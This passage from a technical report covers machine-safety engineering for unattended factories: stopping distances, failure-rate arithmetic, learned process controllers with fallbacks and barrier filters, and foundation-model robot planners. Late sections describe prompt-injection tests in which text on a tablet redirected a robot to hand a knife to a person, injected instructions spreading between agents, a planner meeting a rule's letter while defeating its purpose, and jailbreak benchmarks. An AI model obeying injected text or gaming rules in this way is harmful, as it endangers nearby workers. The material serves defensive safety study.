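Even that figure may be too low for setting the distance. It appears to include the typical wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. Using the longer delay adds about 0.15 seconds, which lengthens the distance by another quarter of a metre.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current ISO 13855, does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, or objects the machine throws out. A technician hurrying to clear a jam could exceed the walking speed the formula assumes.

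An ordinary interlocked gate opens freely and triggers the stop as it opens. If the machine stops slowly, the gate would have to be impractically far from it. A person can walk 32 metres in the 20 seconds that a heavy spindle might take to run down. For these machines, designers use guard locking, in which a bolt holds the gate shut until the safety controller confirms that the machine has stopped.

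### How reliable the stop is

The robot must also stop reliably. Engineers divide the safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction, calculate a PFHD for each part and add them up. Ding and colleagues quote a worked example from Siemens, calculated under both machinery standards, in which a person presses an emergency-stop button, a safety controller processes the signal and two contactors cut the power.

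| Part of the function | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: emergency-stop button | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation: safety controller and its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

A PFHD of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation, or about one every 15 years across a thousand such systems. Both totals are well below the limit of 10⁻⁷ for PL e and SIL 3. These figures apply only to the Siemens parts. For a gate or light curtain, a designer would replace the detection figure and recalculate the total.

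Redundancy and diagnostic coverage make the failure rates this low. Redundancy means that either contactor can cut the power alone, so a single welded contact does not prevent the stop. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by testing itself. If a contactor fails dangerously once in a million hours and the tests catch 99% of those failures, an undetected one occurs once in a hundred million hours.

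Common-cause failures limit the benefit of redundancy. The IEC 62061 calculation used the cautious assumption that a tenth of failures were common-cause, which probably explains why its figure for the contactors is five times higher. Since two accepted methods can differ this much on the same hardware, a PFHD is better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate than as a precise prediction.

An empty floor makes diagnostic coverage harder to maintain. The controller can fully check a contactor only when the contactor switches, and a gate switch only when the gate moves. In a busy plant, this happens many times a day. If a cell runs behind a closed gate for six weeks, one contactor can weld undetected, and the next person to enter then depends on the other contactor. The plant can avoid this by scheduling test stops, which slightly reduce production.

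Adding up every part can also make a safety function look worse than it is. IFA describes a gate that stops five drives, only two of which can reach a person standing there. If each drive contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ and everything else together contributes 1 × 10⁻⁸, counting all five drives gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which narrowly misses PL e. Counting only the two that can reach the person gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, which meets it. This refinement is legitimate, but it relies on the designer knowing where people will stand, and repair staff may climb to places that production workers never visit.

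### Keeping the machine stopped

Stopping the robot protects a technician who is entering the cell. Once the technician is inside, the main danger is that the robot starts again. The beams of a light curtain are clear after the technician has passed through, so a simple controller would treat the cell as empty. ISO therefore requires additional measures against an unexpected restart if a whole person can fit inside the guarded space.

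The usual measure is a manual reset, in which the safety controller keeps the robot stopped until someone confirms that the space is clear. They normally do this with a button outside the fence, placed where they can see the whole cell and nobody inside can reach it. In a remotely run plant, the person resetting the machine may be kilometres away, looking at a camera image with blind spots. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 added a clause on remote access. A cautious plant would still require the person who has just left the cell to do the reset there.

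Lockout gives stronger protection. The technician disconnects each energy source, fixes a personal padlock to each disconnecting switch or valve, releases stored energy such as hydraulic pressure, and then tries to start the machine to confirm that it cannot run. Nobody, including an operator at a remote screen, can restore power until the technician removes the padlock. Lockout is a working procedure and has no PL. It fails if a technician in a hurry skips it, but no software fault or network intruder can undo it.

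Some work has to be done with the power on, because a technician who is tracing an intermittent fault or teaching a robot a new position needs to watch the robot move. Other safety functions then protect the technician, such as a speed limit enforced by the drive or a hand-held switch that stops the robot as soon as it is released. These functions have to work for as long as the technician is inside the robot cell.

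### What a lost operator does to the numbers

Process plants rely on several layers of protection, and engineers estimate the risk by multiplying. Suppose the temperature control of an industrial oven fails once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and an operator fails to shut off the gas one time in ten. A separate safety system then fails to close its own valve one time in a hundred. The frequency of a dangerous overheating is

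0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. Without the operator it is 0.001 per year, ten times worse. To get back to the original figure, the safety system may fail only one time in a thousand, which raises the requirement from the top of SIL 1 to the top of SIL 2.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) set out this method for British fuel depots after Buncefield. The full calculation adds up the results for every initiating event. The once-in-ten-years figure is close to the lowest failure rate a company may claim for an ordinary control system. Unless the company designs and manages the system to IEC 61511, it must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 a year, even if its own records show a lower rate. A learned controller doing the same job would presumably face the same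 limit.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. British regulators who reviewed early calculations made after Buncefield found optimistic estimates of human error, double counting of the benefit from human tasks, and no allowance for common-cause failures.

A plant cannot automatically claim a tenfold risk reduction for an operator's response to an alarm. The operator must notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, decide what to do and act while the hazard can still be prevented. According to the Process Safety Leadership Group, the alarm also needs its own sensor, the response needs regular practice, and an operator must always be available. Even then, the plant may not claim that an ordinary alarm response fails less than one time in ten. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for judging whether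 a response justifies even that claim.

Someone in a remote control room can meet these conditions if the alarm arrives promptly and a remotely operated valve can end the danger. The plant loses the factor of ten if someone must walk to a hand-operated valve and nobody is on site. It can sometimes recover the factor by raising the alarm earlier, but not for an oven that overheats in three minutes. In one of the Group's examples, a tank fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and the level rises 0.2 metres in the five minutes staff have to stop the flow. If a technician needed 40 minutes to arrive, the alarm would have to sound 1.6 metres below the danger level, which would leave about 8% of the tank's 20-metre height unused.

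Under the Group's rules, engineers may not count occasional, informal checks as protection, so removing a night worker who might have smelled hot insulation does not change the result of the calculation.

### Whether an empty floor justifies a lower rating

The required rating may fall if fewer people are exposed to a hazard. For the fast robot arm, rare exposure reduces the requirement from PL e to PL d, which permits ten times as many dangerous failures. The definition of rare exposure matters because the saving could be considerable across a whole plant.

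IFA counts exposure as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. It recommends using an average, and gives a machining centre set up once a year as a clear example of rare exposure. TechOverflow's *ISO 13849* (2026), a personal blog, interprets the newer edition more strictly, applying the one-twentieth limit to each shift. More than 24 minutes of exposure in an eight-hour shift would then count as frequent, even if it happened only once a month.

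The two readings give opposite answers for a typical lights-out cell. Suppose a technician spends four hours a month in a cell that runs for 720 hours. Averaged over the month, the technician is in the cell 0.6% of the time, far below a twentieth. Over the shift when the repair takes place, the figure is 50%. IFA is the more authoritative source, but it was describing the 2015 edition, and the chart is guidance rather than a binding rule, so a designer could defend either answer.

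The choice matters less if the designer rates each task separately, as IFA's procedure requires. People seldom enter the cell while it runs by itself, so the designer can reasonably claim rare exposure for the function that stops the robot when the gate opens. The speed limit that protects a technician during a powered repair is needed only when someone is inside, so it makes little sense to average exposure over the hours when the cell is empty. American records of robot deaths, many of them during maintenance, support the stricter treatment.

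Process engineers face a similar problem with the probability that someone is present when an accident happens. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows a plant to count people's absence as reducing the risk only if it is independent of the accident, and it is not independent if staff have to go in and investigate. For example, the oven without an operator overheats dangerously 0.001 times a year. If people are in the hall 1% of the time, whether or not the oven is overheating, the chance that an overheating catches someone there is 0.00001 a year. If the early signs bring a technician to the oven in half of all cases, the chance is about 0.0005 a year, fifty times higher.

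A plant may claim low exposure for faults that occur at random, such as a robot arm moving unexpectedly while the cell is closed, but not for jams, leaks and overheating, because people go in to deal with them. If the plant takes credit for a technician's response to an alarm, it cannot also count that technician as absent when it estimates exposure, unless the technician can respond without entering the danger area.

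Low exposure at each plant can also add up to high exposure for one person. A contractor who repairs machines in twenty lights-out factories may spend every working day inside one of them, exposed to the hazards of powered repair for much of the year, even though each factory's floor is almost always empty. The Group's guidance requires an assessment of individual risk to include all the risks a person faces, but no single factory has the information to add them up.

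## Learned process controllers and the limits placed around them

An ordinary controller runs the process, and a safety function acts only when something has gone wrong. The better the controller works, the less often the plant needs the safety function. In process plants the controller is usually a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adjusts a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. PID control works well for one measurement and one valve. It works poorly when several valves affect each other or the weather keeps disturbing the process, so people often run those parts of a plant by hand. The best-known learned controller in a chemical plant took over this kind of work.

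### How a controller learns

Most learned process controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a systematic form of trial and error. At each step the controller reads the state of the process, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the controller's rule for choosing actions to raise the total reward over time. Because the controller has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, engineers usually train it on a simulator. They can also use recorded plant data, but these cover only what the previous controller did and include few extreme conditions.

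*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that ran the heating network of a German research factory. Every 180 seconds, it read three temperatures in each heat store, the demand for heat, the factory's other electricity use, current energy prices and which units were on. It then picked one of three settings for each of four devices (a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produced both heat and electricity), which gave 81 combinations. A conventional PLC carried out the choice and still operated the pumps and valves itself.

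The reward determines which mistakes training removes. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a controller for a simulated chemical reactor reads two temperatures and sets a valve opening u between 0 and 1. The penalty at each step is

u² + 10⁶ × (C − C_ref)²

where C is the concentration of the reactant and C_ref is its target. With these weights, a concentration error of 0.001 costs as much as a fully open valve. The paper then multiplies the penalty by a factor that rises from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at the end. Halfway through, the factor is only about 0.08. This suits a study of steady running, but training would barely discourage a dangerous overshoot during start-up.

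### Learned control in working plants

The best-documented deployment is on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant during the first trial, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, the control-equipment company that supplied the software, sponsored that article and is the source of most other accounts of the project.

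The two companies trained the controller on a simulator of the column. According to Yokogawa (2022), they then compared its proposals with past and live data and asked veteran operators whether the proposals satisfied them. For six months, operators reviewed the proposed settings and typed in the ones they accepted. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the software set the valves itself for 840 hours. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. Existing alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed active throughout.

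People watched the trial closely. Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recall that operators phoned several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of tests. During testing, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. By 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

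Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the model was replaced after a shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The later interview article says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. They may refer to different shutdowns. If the same model kept working, rather than being replaced, that is some evidence that it tolerates distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it now meets.

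The fallback at Yokkaichi is to stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system. But conventional automation had never managed these two valves, so someone must again adjust them every 15 minutes. That person can work from a control room rather than on the floor. A plant without a trained operator on duty at all hours would need a simple automatic controller to take over, or a safe way to shut the column down.

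Google's data centres were the best-known earlier example. In 2016 its AI subsidiary DeepMind reported that a learned system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. That system made recommendations for people to carry out. By 2018 a newer version controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the action that would save the most energy within its safety constraints. The local control system checked the choice again before acting on it. Although data centres have few people among their machines, Google kept operators in charge of the cooling, and they could switch back to conventional rules at any time.

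In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger project at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Several learned controllers work together to run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases after simulator training and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Initial results showed that the controllers used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. Operators still intervened, but much less often.

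Learned control is becoming standard equipment. The latest version of Yokogawa's CENTUM control system, on sale since 19 November 2026, includes AI functions as standard and supports AI control, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). A plant may therefore be able to adopt a learned controller without the 18-month project that Yokkaichi needed, and perhaps with less checking.

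Results from the German heating network were less encouraging. The table compares the learned controller with the factory's rule-based one over 90 simulated days and three days of live operation.

| Measure | Simulation, rule-based | Simulation, learned | Live, rule-based | Live, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
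| Energy efficiency, % | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions, g per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The learned controller's good results in simulation did not fully carry over to the real network. In simulation, it did better than the rule-based controller on all four measures. On the real network, it kept only a small advantage in emissions, and its temperature shortfall was three times that of the rule-based controller. This happened even though the simulator had matched the measured electricity and gas totals to within about 6% in a two-day check. The size of the gap is uncertain because three days is a short trial and the two live runs started from different conditions.

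Much other research does not include a live test. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports that a learned controller saved about 4% of energy compared with the controller installed on a factory's compressed-air system. The test used recorded demand from the factory, so the real compressors never received the learned controller's commands.

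### Fixed limits on the output

The simplest way to bound a learned controller is to limit its commands. For example, a few lines of code can keep a heating valve between 20% and 70% open and let it move by no more than 5% a minute. An engineer can check this code completely, and it works whatever the model does and whatever the sensors read. The controller at Yokkaichi also runs within rule-based limits.

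A fixed limit keeps a valve's opening within a set range, but this doesn't guarantee that the process is safe. A 70% opening may be right at 150 °C and dangerous at 179 °C. Settings that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, such as a high feed rate with little cooling. Fixed limits that are safe in every condition have to suit the worst one, which makes them tighter than necessary the rest of the time.

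Some designs therefore restrict the kind of decision the model makes. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), experts write the operating recipe for a chemical process and design its PID controllers. The learned model changes only their settings, within a range the experts have certified. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gu uses learning to discover good settings, which a simple PID controller then applies. On a simulated industrial benchmark, this combination matched the performance of the best learned controller and kept the reliability of conventional control.

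Such restrictions can reduce performance. The German heating controller could choose only from preset temperatures and had to run each heat and power unit for at least three hours at a time. Lademann and colleagues say these limits made the controller more stable but restricted how much it could improve on the old rules.

### A simple controller in reserve

Another approach lets the learned controller run freely until a monitor detects a problem, then switches to a simple, proven reserve controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed this approach, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that engineers could run new control software without trusting it. The learned controller can be as complicated as its designers like because the safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the reserve controller, which are all simple enough to check.

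The monitor must switch to the reserve controller early enough for it to recover. Suppose an oven must stay below 180 °C and its temperature can rise by at most 2 °C a minute. If the monitor checks once a minute and the reserve controller needs two minutes to stop the rise, the temperature can climb another 6 °C after the last acceptable reading. The monitor therefore has to switch at 174 °C, which leaves the top 6 °C of the range unavailable for normal operation.

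The German heating network has a similar fallback, although Lademann and colleagues don't call it Simplex. In production mode, the middle of the buffer store must stay between 45 °C and 85 °C. If the temperature leaves that range, the PLC restores the rule-based controller. The fallback thus acts after the process has crossed the limit, which may be tolerable for a tank of hot water but would be too late for a reaction that speeds up as it gets hotter.

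The learned controller takes over again as soon as the temperature returns to the permitted range. If its rule is wrong for the current conditions, it may push the temperature out of range again, and in an unattended plant it could alternate with the fallback controller all night. The published results include the temperature shortfalls but not the number of times the fallback took over. A plant could guard against repeated switching by requiring a person to approve the return to learned control after a second or third switch.

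The guarantee also depends on the monitor's sensors and on the reserve controller's ability to return the plant to a safe state. Worn pumps or a new raw material can invalidate a recovery test that the plant passed two years earlier, and this is hard to notice if the reserve controller seldom runs.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each of the learned controller's actions before it reaches the plant. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the filter passes safe actions through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative.

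Many filters decide what is safe with a control barrier function. This is a formula, h, that is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For an oven with a limit of 180 °C, h can simply be 180 minus the temperature. At each step the filter enforces the rule

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the remaining margin the process may use in one step. If the thermometer reads 170 °C, h is 10. With γ = 0.2, the next value of h must be at least 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the next reading may not exceed 172 °C.

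Suppose the learned controller commands the heating valve to open by another 10 percentage points, and the filter's model of the oven predicts half a degree of warming for each point. The oven would reach 175 °C, where h is only 5. The filter cuts the increase to 4 points, which leads to 172 °C. At the next step the margin is 8 °C and the temperature may rise by a fifth of that, to 173.6 °C. Whatever the controller commands, the permitted steps shrink as the temperature nears 180 °C, and the reading never passes that limit.

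This guarantee applies to the thermometer's reading. If the thermometer reads 5 °C low, the filter still permits the same steps, even though the oven is 5 °C hotter than the reading.

| Step | Highest permitted reading, °C | True temperature, °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 170.0 | 175.0 |
| 1 | 172.0 | 177.0 |
| 2 | 173.6 | 178.6 |
| 3 | 174.9 | 179.9 |
| 4 | 175.9 | 180.9 |
| 10 | 178.9 | 183.9 |
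| Eventually | 180.0 | 185.0 |

The oven exceeds its real limit at the fourth step and can approach 185 °C, but the filter registers no violation, even though it is working as designed.

### What else the filter assumes

A filter also needs a correct model of the plant to predict what each action will do. Suppose the thermometer is accurate, but an unexpected side reaction adds 1 °C at every step. If the learned controller keeps applying as much heat as the filter allows, the temperature again settles at 185 °C, where the filter requires 1 °C of cooling per step and the side reaction cancels it. With γ = 0.5, the oven would exceed its limit by only 2 °C. But the larger γ would also have allowed it to jump from 170 °C to 175 °C in a single step, and a faster approach takes more cooling power to stop.

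The equipment must be strong enough to carry out the filter's corrections. If the oven is at 170 °C with the heat off and the cooling fully on, and the reaction still adds 3 °C, the next reading will be 173 °C and no available action will satisfy the rule. Predictive safety filters reduce this problem by calculating several steps ahead and accepting an action only if the process ends in a region where the filter can keep it safe. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) handles the problem by shrinking the permitted region to allow for limited actuators, outside disturbances and movement between readings.

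Engineers often lack an accurate model of the plant, so Yin and colleagues train the filter itself by reinforcement learning. In their simulations it was safer than both a conventional predictive filter and an ordinary neural network, and it needed less computing time. They also give a mathematical test that can certify the trained filter as safe. The test depends more on a model than the training does, because it requires the plant's equations and assumes they are linear. It also assumes that the filter solves its calculation exactly. The fast version stops after a few rounds, such as ten, so an operator who relies on the certificate would have to run the slower version that reaches an exact solution.

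Even a filter with a good model protects only the limits its designers wrote down. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a barrier filter on simulated machines, including small four-rotor drones. On six control tasks, no test run broke a protected limit, but the filtered controllers broke speed and angle limits that the filter did not cover. Controllers trained with a penalty for every kind of violation had a 0% violation rate on those limits. On a simulated walking robot, the filtered controller broke the one protected limit on 2.4% of steps, compared with 0.0% for a controller trained with penalties.

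The filter had a clearer advantage during training, when a learned controller makes most of its mistakes. On one drone task it allowed 5.7 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 and 24.5 for two penalty-based methods. This would matter to a plant that let its controller keep learning on live equipment. However, none of these figures comes from a factory. Several violations per 1,000 steps would also be unacceptable for a limit that protects people, since 5.7 per 1,000 is more than two a day at one step every three minutes.

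Extra margin can cover some of these errors, but it reduces output. To allow for a thermometer that might read 5 °C low, the oven's owner could set the filter's limit to 175 °C. If the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, running 5 °C cooler makes the reaction about 29% slower. The thermometer is accurate nearly all the time, and during that time the owner loses output for no visible benefit. A second thermometer would probably cost far less than the lost production. Comparing the two thermometers' readings would reveal the drift, which is a simple form of fault detection.

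### Why the safety controller stays separate

A safety filter usually runs alongside the learned controller and reads the same sensors, so a drifting thermometer is a common-cause failure. A safety controller with its own thermometer avoids this problem. If it is set to shut off the heat at 183 °C, it will do so when the oven reaches that temperature, even if the filter's thermometer shows 178 °C and the filter does not act. Sakura described the principle at Yokkaichi in similar terms: "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

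This separate protection is still needed even after a long record of good operation. If a controller runs for four years (about 35,000 hours) without a dangerous failure, the usual statistical method gives 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once in 12,000 hours. Even SIL 1 permits no more than one in 100,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, and a change of raw material could quickly make that assumption false.

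Learned control can also make the safety system act more often. A controller rewarded for saving energy or raising output will often run close to a limit, because the best result tends to lie there. In the layers-of-protection example, the gas-fired oven's ordinary control triggers the safety system once in ten years, and without an operator the oven overheats dangerously once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller pushes the oven to the shut-off point once a year, the same safety system allows a dangerous overheating once in 100 years, ten times as often. The plant can detect this by counting how often the safety system acts and comparing that rate with the one in its original risk assessment.

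## Foundation-model planners and robot policies on the factory floor

Engineers can put upper and lower limits on the numbers a learned process controller sets, such as valve openings. A foundation-model planner instead selects actions, such as which part to move or which machine to start, and a sequence of individually acceptable actions can be dangerous. Useful limits on a planner therefore have to account for the order of the steps and the objects nearby. Robot policies have a similar problem, because the safety of a movement depends on what the robot is holding and what is underneath it.

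### From an order to machine calls

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small demonstration line that puts up to five wooden blocks on a plate. A hexagonal conveyor connects six stations. One dispenses empty plates, two insert blocks, and the others inspect the product, strip faulty plates and hand finished ones to a delivery vehicle. The planner is an open-weight language model running on a single workstation.

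An order for five identical blocks reaches the model as text. Before each turn, other software adds a description of the plant to the prompt, including where the plates are, which parts of the belt are occupied and what the last inspection found. The model replies with a function call, which is a request to run one named machine function with given settings. The call that moves a plate, for example, specifies the side of the hexagon, the direction and the plate's number. A small server at the station passes the call to the machine through OPC UA, a standard communication protocol for industrial equipment. The model then gets the result and chooses the next call. This order takes at least 18 calls.

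A model can also write the whole program in advance. Köhle and colleagues suggest that the model try out a sequence in simulation and that an engineer review the result before real machines run it. The finished program does the same thing every time, so engineers can test it like any other controller code. But it can handle only faults that someone foresaw, whereas a live planner can adapt when something unexpected happens.

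The researchers tested this ability with faults that raised no alarm. They gave three arrangements of the model ten attempts at each fault, and the table shows the share of attempts that completed the order.

| Hidden fault | A coordinator directing station agents | Station agents messaging each other | One agent controlling everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every block at the first station is defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
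| The first station reports inserting blocks but places none | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The conveyor reports moving a plate that stays where it is | 100% | 50% | 40% |

All three arrangements completed at least 90% of the routine orders, but none dealt reliably with every fault. When the blocks were defective, the coordinator usually kept sending plates between assembly and inspection until time ran out, a loop that could waste material all night on a real, unattended line. Even its two successful attempts took more than 250 calls each.

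The planner's success also depends on an accurate description of the plant. The simulator tracks each plate's true position, even when the conveyor wrongly reports a move. A real plant would need a separate sensor to detect the plate. Without one, the planner would have to rely on the conveyor's false report, much as the supervisors at Buncefield relied on a screen that showed a steady level while the tank filled.

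### From a camera image to a moving arm

A planner of this kind produces movement only indirectly, through a robot policy, which developers often call a vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the technical summary of a planner for robots, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs but only text as output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a robot policy that takes in text and images and is small enough to run on a local computer.

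Suppose a robot is instructed to put a bracket in the left-hand tray. A typical policy uses the instruction, camera images and current joint angles to produce a short series of target positions for the joints and gripper. An ordinary motion controller drives the motors to those targets, and then the policy produces the next series from new images. If each series lasts half a second and the gripper moves at one metre per second, the robot travels 50 cm using one set of images. A hand that enters the tray just after those images are taken has no effect on the movement until the next series begins.

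General-purpose models can also control a robot arm directly, but slowly. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an NVIDIA report on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The model succeeded much more often than a specialised policy on a set of robot tasks, but took about 285 times as long for each response. If the policy responds in a tenth of a second, GPT-6 Astra would need almost half a minute. This is one reason to have a planner choose the steps and a faster policy carry them out.

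### What is in use and what is on trial

凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes one of the most advanced factory trials, in which Apollo 2 humanoid robots, made by the American company Apptronik, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz car lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A Gemini planner kept track of the job while a policy, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. The robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, and they succeeded 96% of the time.

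The project is still a proof of concept. Google has not disclosed how long a task took or the pace of the line. It has also not disclosed the number of attempts, so nobody outside the project can judge how precise the 96% is. Apptronik's chief executive said performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line, as 宋 (2026) reported in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

Even if the figure is exact, it is low for an unattended shift. If each attempt is one bracket and the robot attempts one a minute, it fails about 19 times in eight hours. Most of these failures are probably harmless missed grasps, but something has to notice and correct each one. The same policy is much less reliable at some other tasks. In Google's own tests, it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*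 (2026). Its predecessor's success rates on these tasks were 0%, 29% and 0%.

*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes robots from the Chinese company Aitu that already handle soft, slippery fabric in garment factories. The learned motor-assembly robots worked near people, and Amazon's DeepFleet runs in warehouses. None of these systems provides evidence from a factory floor without people.

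Language-model planners that direct whole production lines are mostly at the laboratory stage. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 publications and placed 75% of the systems at the prototype or early validation stage. Only eight publications (9.1%) offered evidence related to deployment. The systems more often assisted users or monitored equipment than they planned and scheduled production. The review may miss systems that companies keep private, and it appeared in May 2026, before the latest models.

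### How plans and movements go wrong

A plan can look valid and still break a physical constraint that nobody stated. Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a set of tests in which general-purpose models control a robot arm. In one test, GPT-6 Astra delivered a cup of milk to the right basket but carried it directly over a power strip. A conventional collision check would accept this route because the cup touches nothing. A factory planner could similarly route a dripping casting over an open electrical cabinet.

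Engineers therefore have to write down facts that a worker would take for granted, and the list can never be complete. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, the prompt for a laboratory production system includes the fact that a part needs transport if its next step happens in a different module.

Other failures begin when a model misreads the scene. In another RoboRisk test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon kept moving a knife above a hand that had entered the target basket. The outcome alone does not show whether the model missed the hand or detected it and continued anyway.

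A planner that reads labels, screens and documents can also mistake their contents for instructions, a problem called prompt injection. In a simulated RoboRisk test, text on a tablet told the robot to put a knife in a person's hand, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lifted the knife instead of the ketchup its user had requested. In a factory, the text could be on a crate or in a supplier's data sheet. This was the only injection that worked among the stronger models, but RoboRisk has just 14 injection tasks. When Köhle and colleagues let station agents exchange messages, each message entered the receiving model in the same form as a user's request, so an injected instruction could spread from one agent to the next.

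Some plans follow a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a lathe must be lubricated in its first idle hour after 500 hours of running. A planner told to finish orders as early as possible fills every idle hour with another job, so the lathe is never lubricated. Each night's plan is valid, but the bearings wear out. Engineers can prevent this with a fixed limit, such as no new jobs after 520 hours, but they have to recognise the problem first.

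Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If two robots run the same policy and a new batch of brackets is shinier than any in its training data, both may fail within minutes, so neither is a good backup for the other. This common-cause failure can affect every plant that uses the policy. Installing each new version on one robot first can catch a bad update, but it doesn't protect against unfamiliar brackets that reach all the robots at once.

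### Tests of physical safety

The first tests mostly asked models questions about danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of such questions based partly on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo gave the desired answer to about 90% of the injury questions.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found larger weaknesses with a harder version of the test. The best models identified the likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average, but with video, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. In another task, models saw 164 images along with a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and had to point to suitable objects. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of responses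 broke a limit, most often a gripper limit. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Google added two tests in 2026. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July, covers how a planner handles safety and uncertainty during a task. For example, the planner should refuse an unsafe command and flag an impossible one (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*). ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November, consists of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, while the earlier planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%. Argon's score does not apply to the policy that moved the robots' arms at Mercedes-Benz, and it describes single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have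 a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

RoboRisk tests models' behavior as well as their knowledge. It has 105 tabletop tasks, 92 simulated and 13 on a real arm. People judged a run harmful if the robot caused harm or created a clear danger, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The table gives the percentage of harmful runs with and without a set of safety checks called LEASH.

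| Model | Simulation, no checks | Simulation, LEASH | Real arm, no checks | Real arm, LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 | 1.4 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
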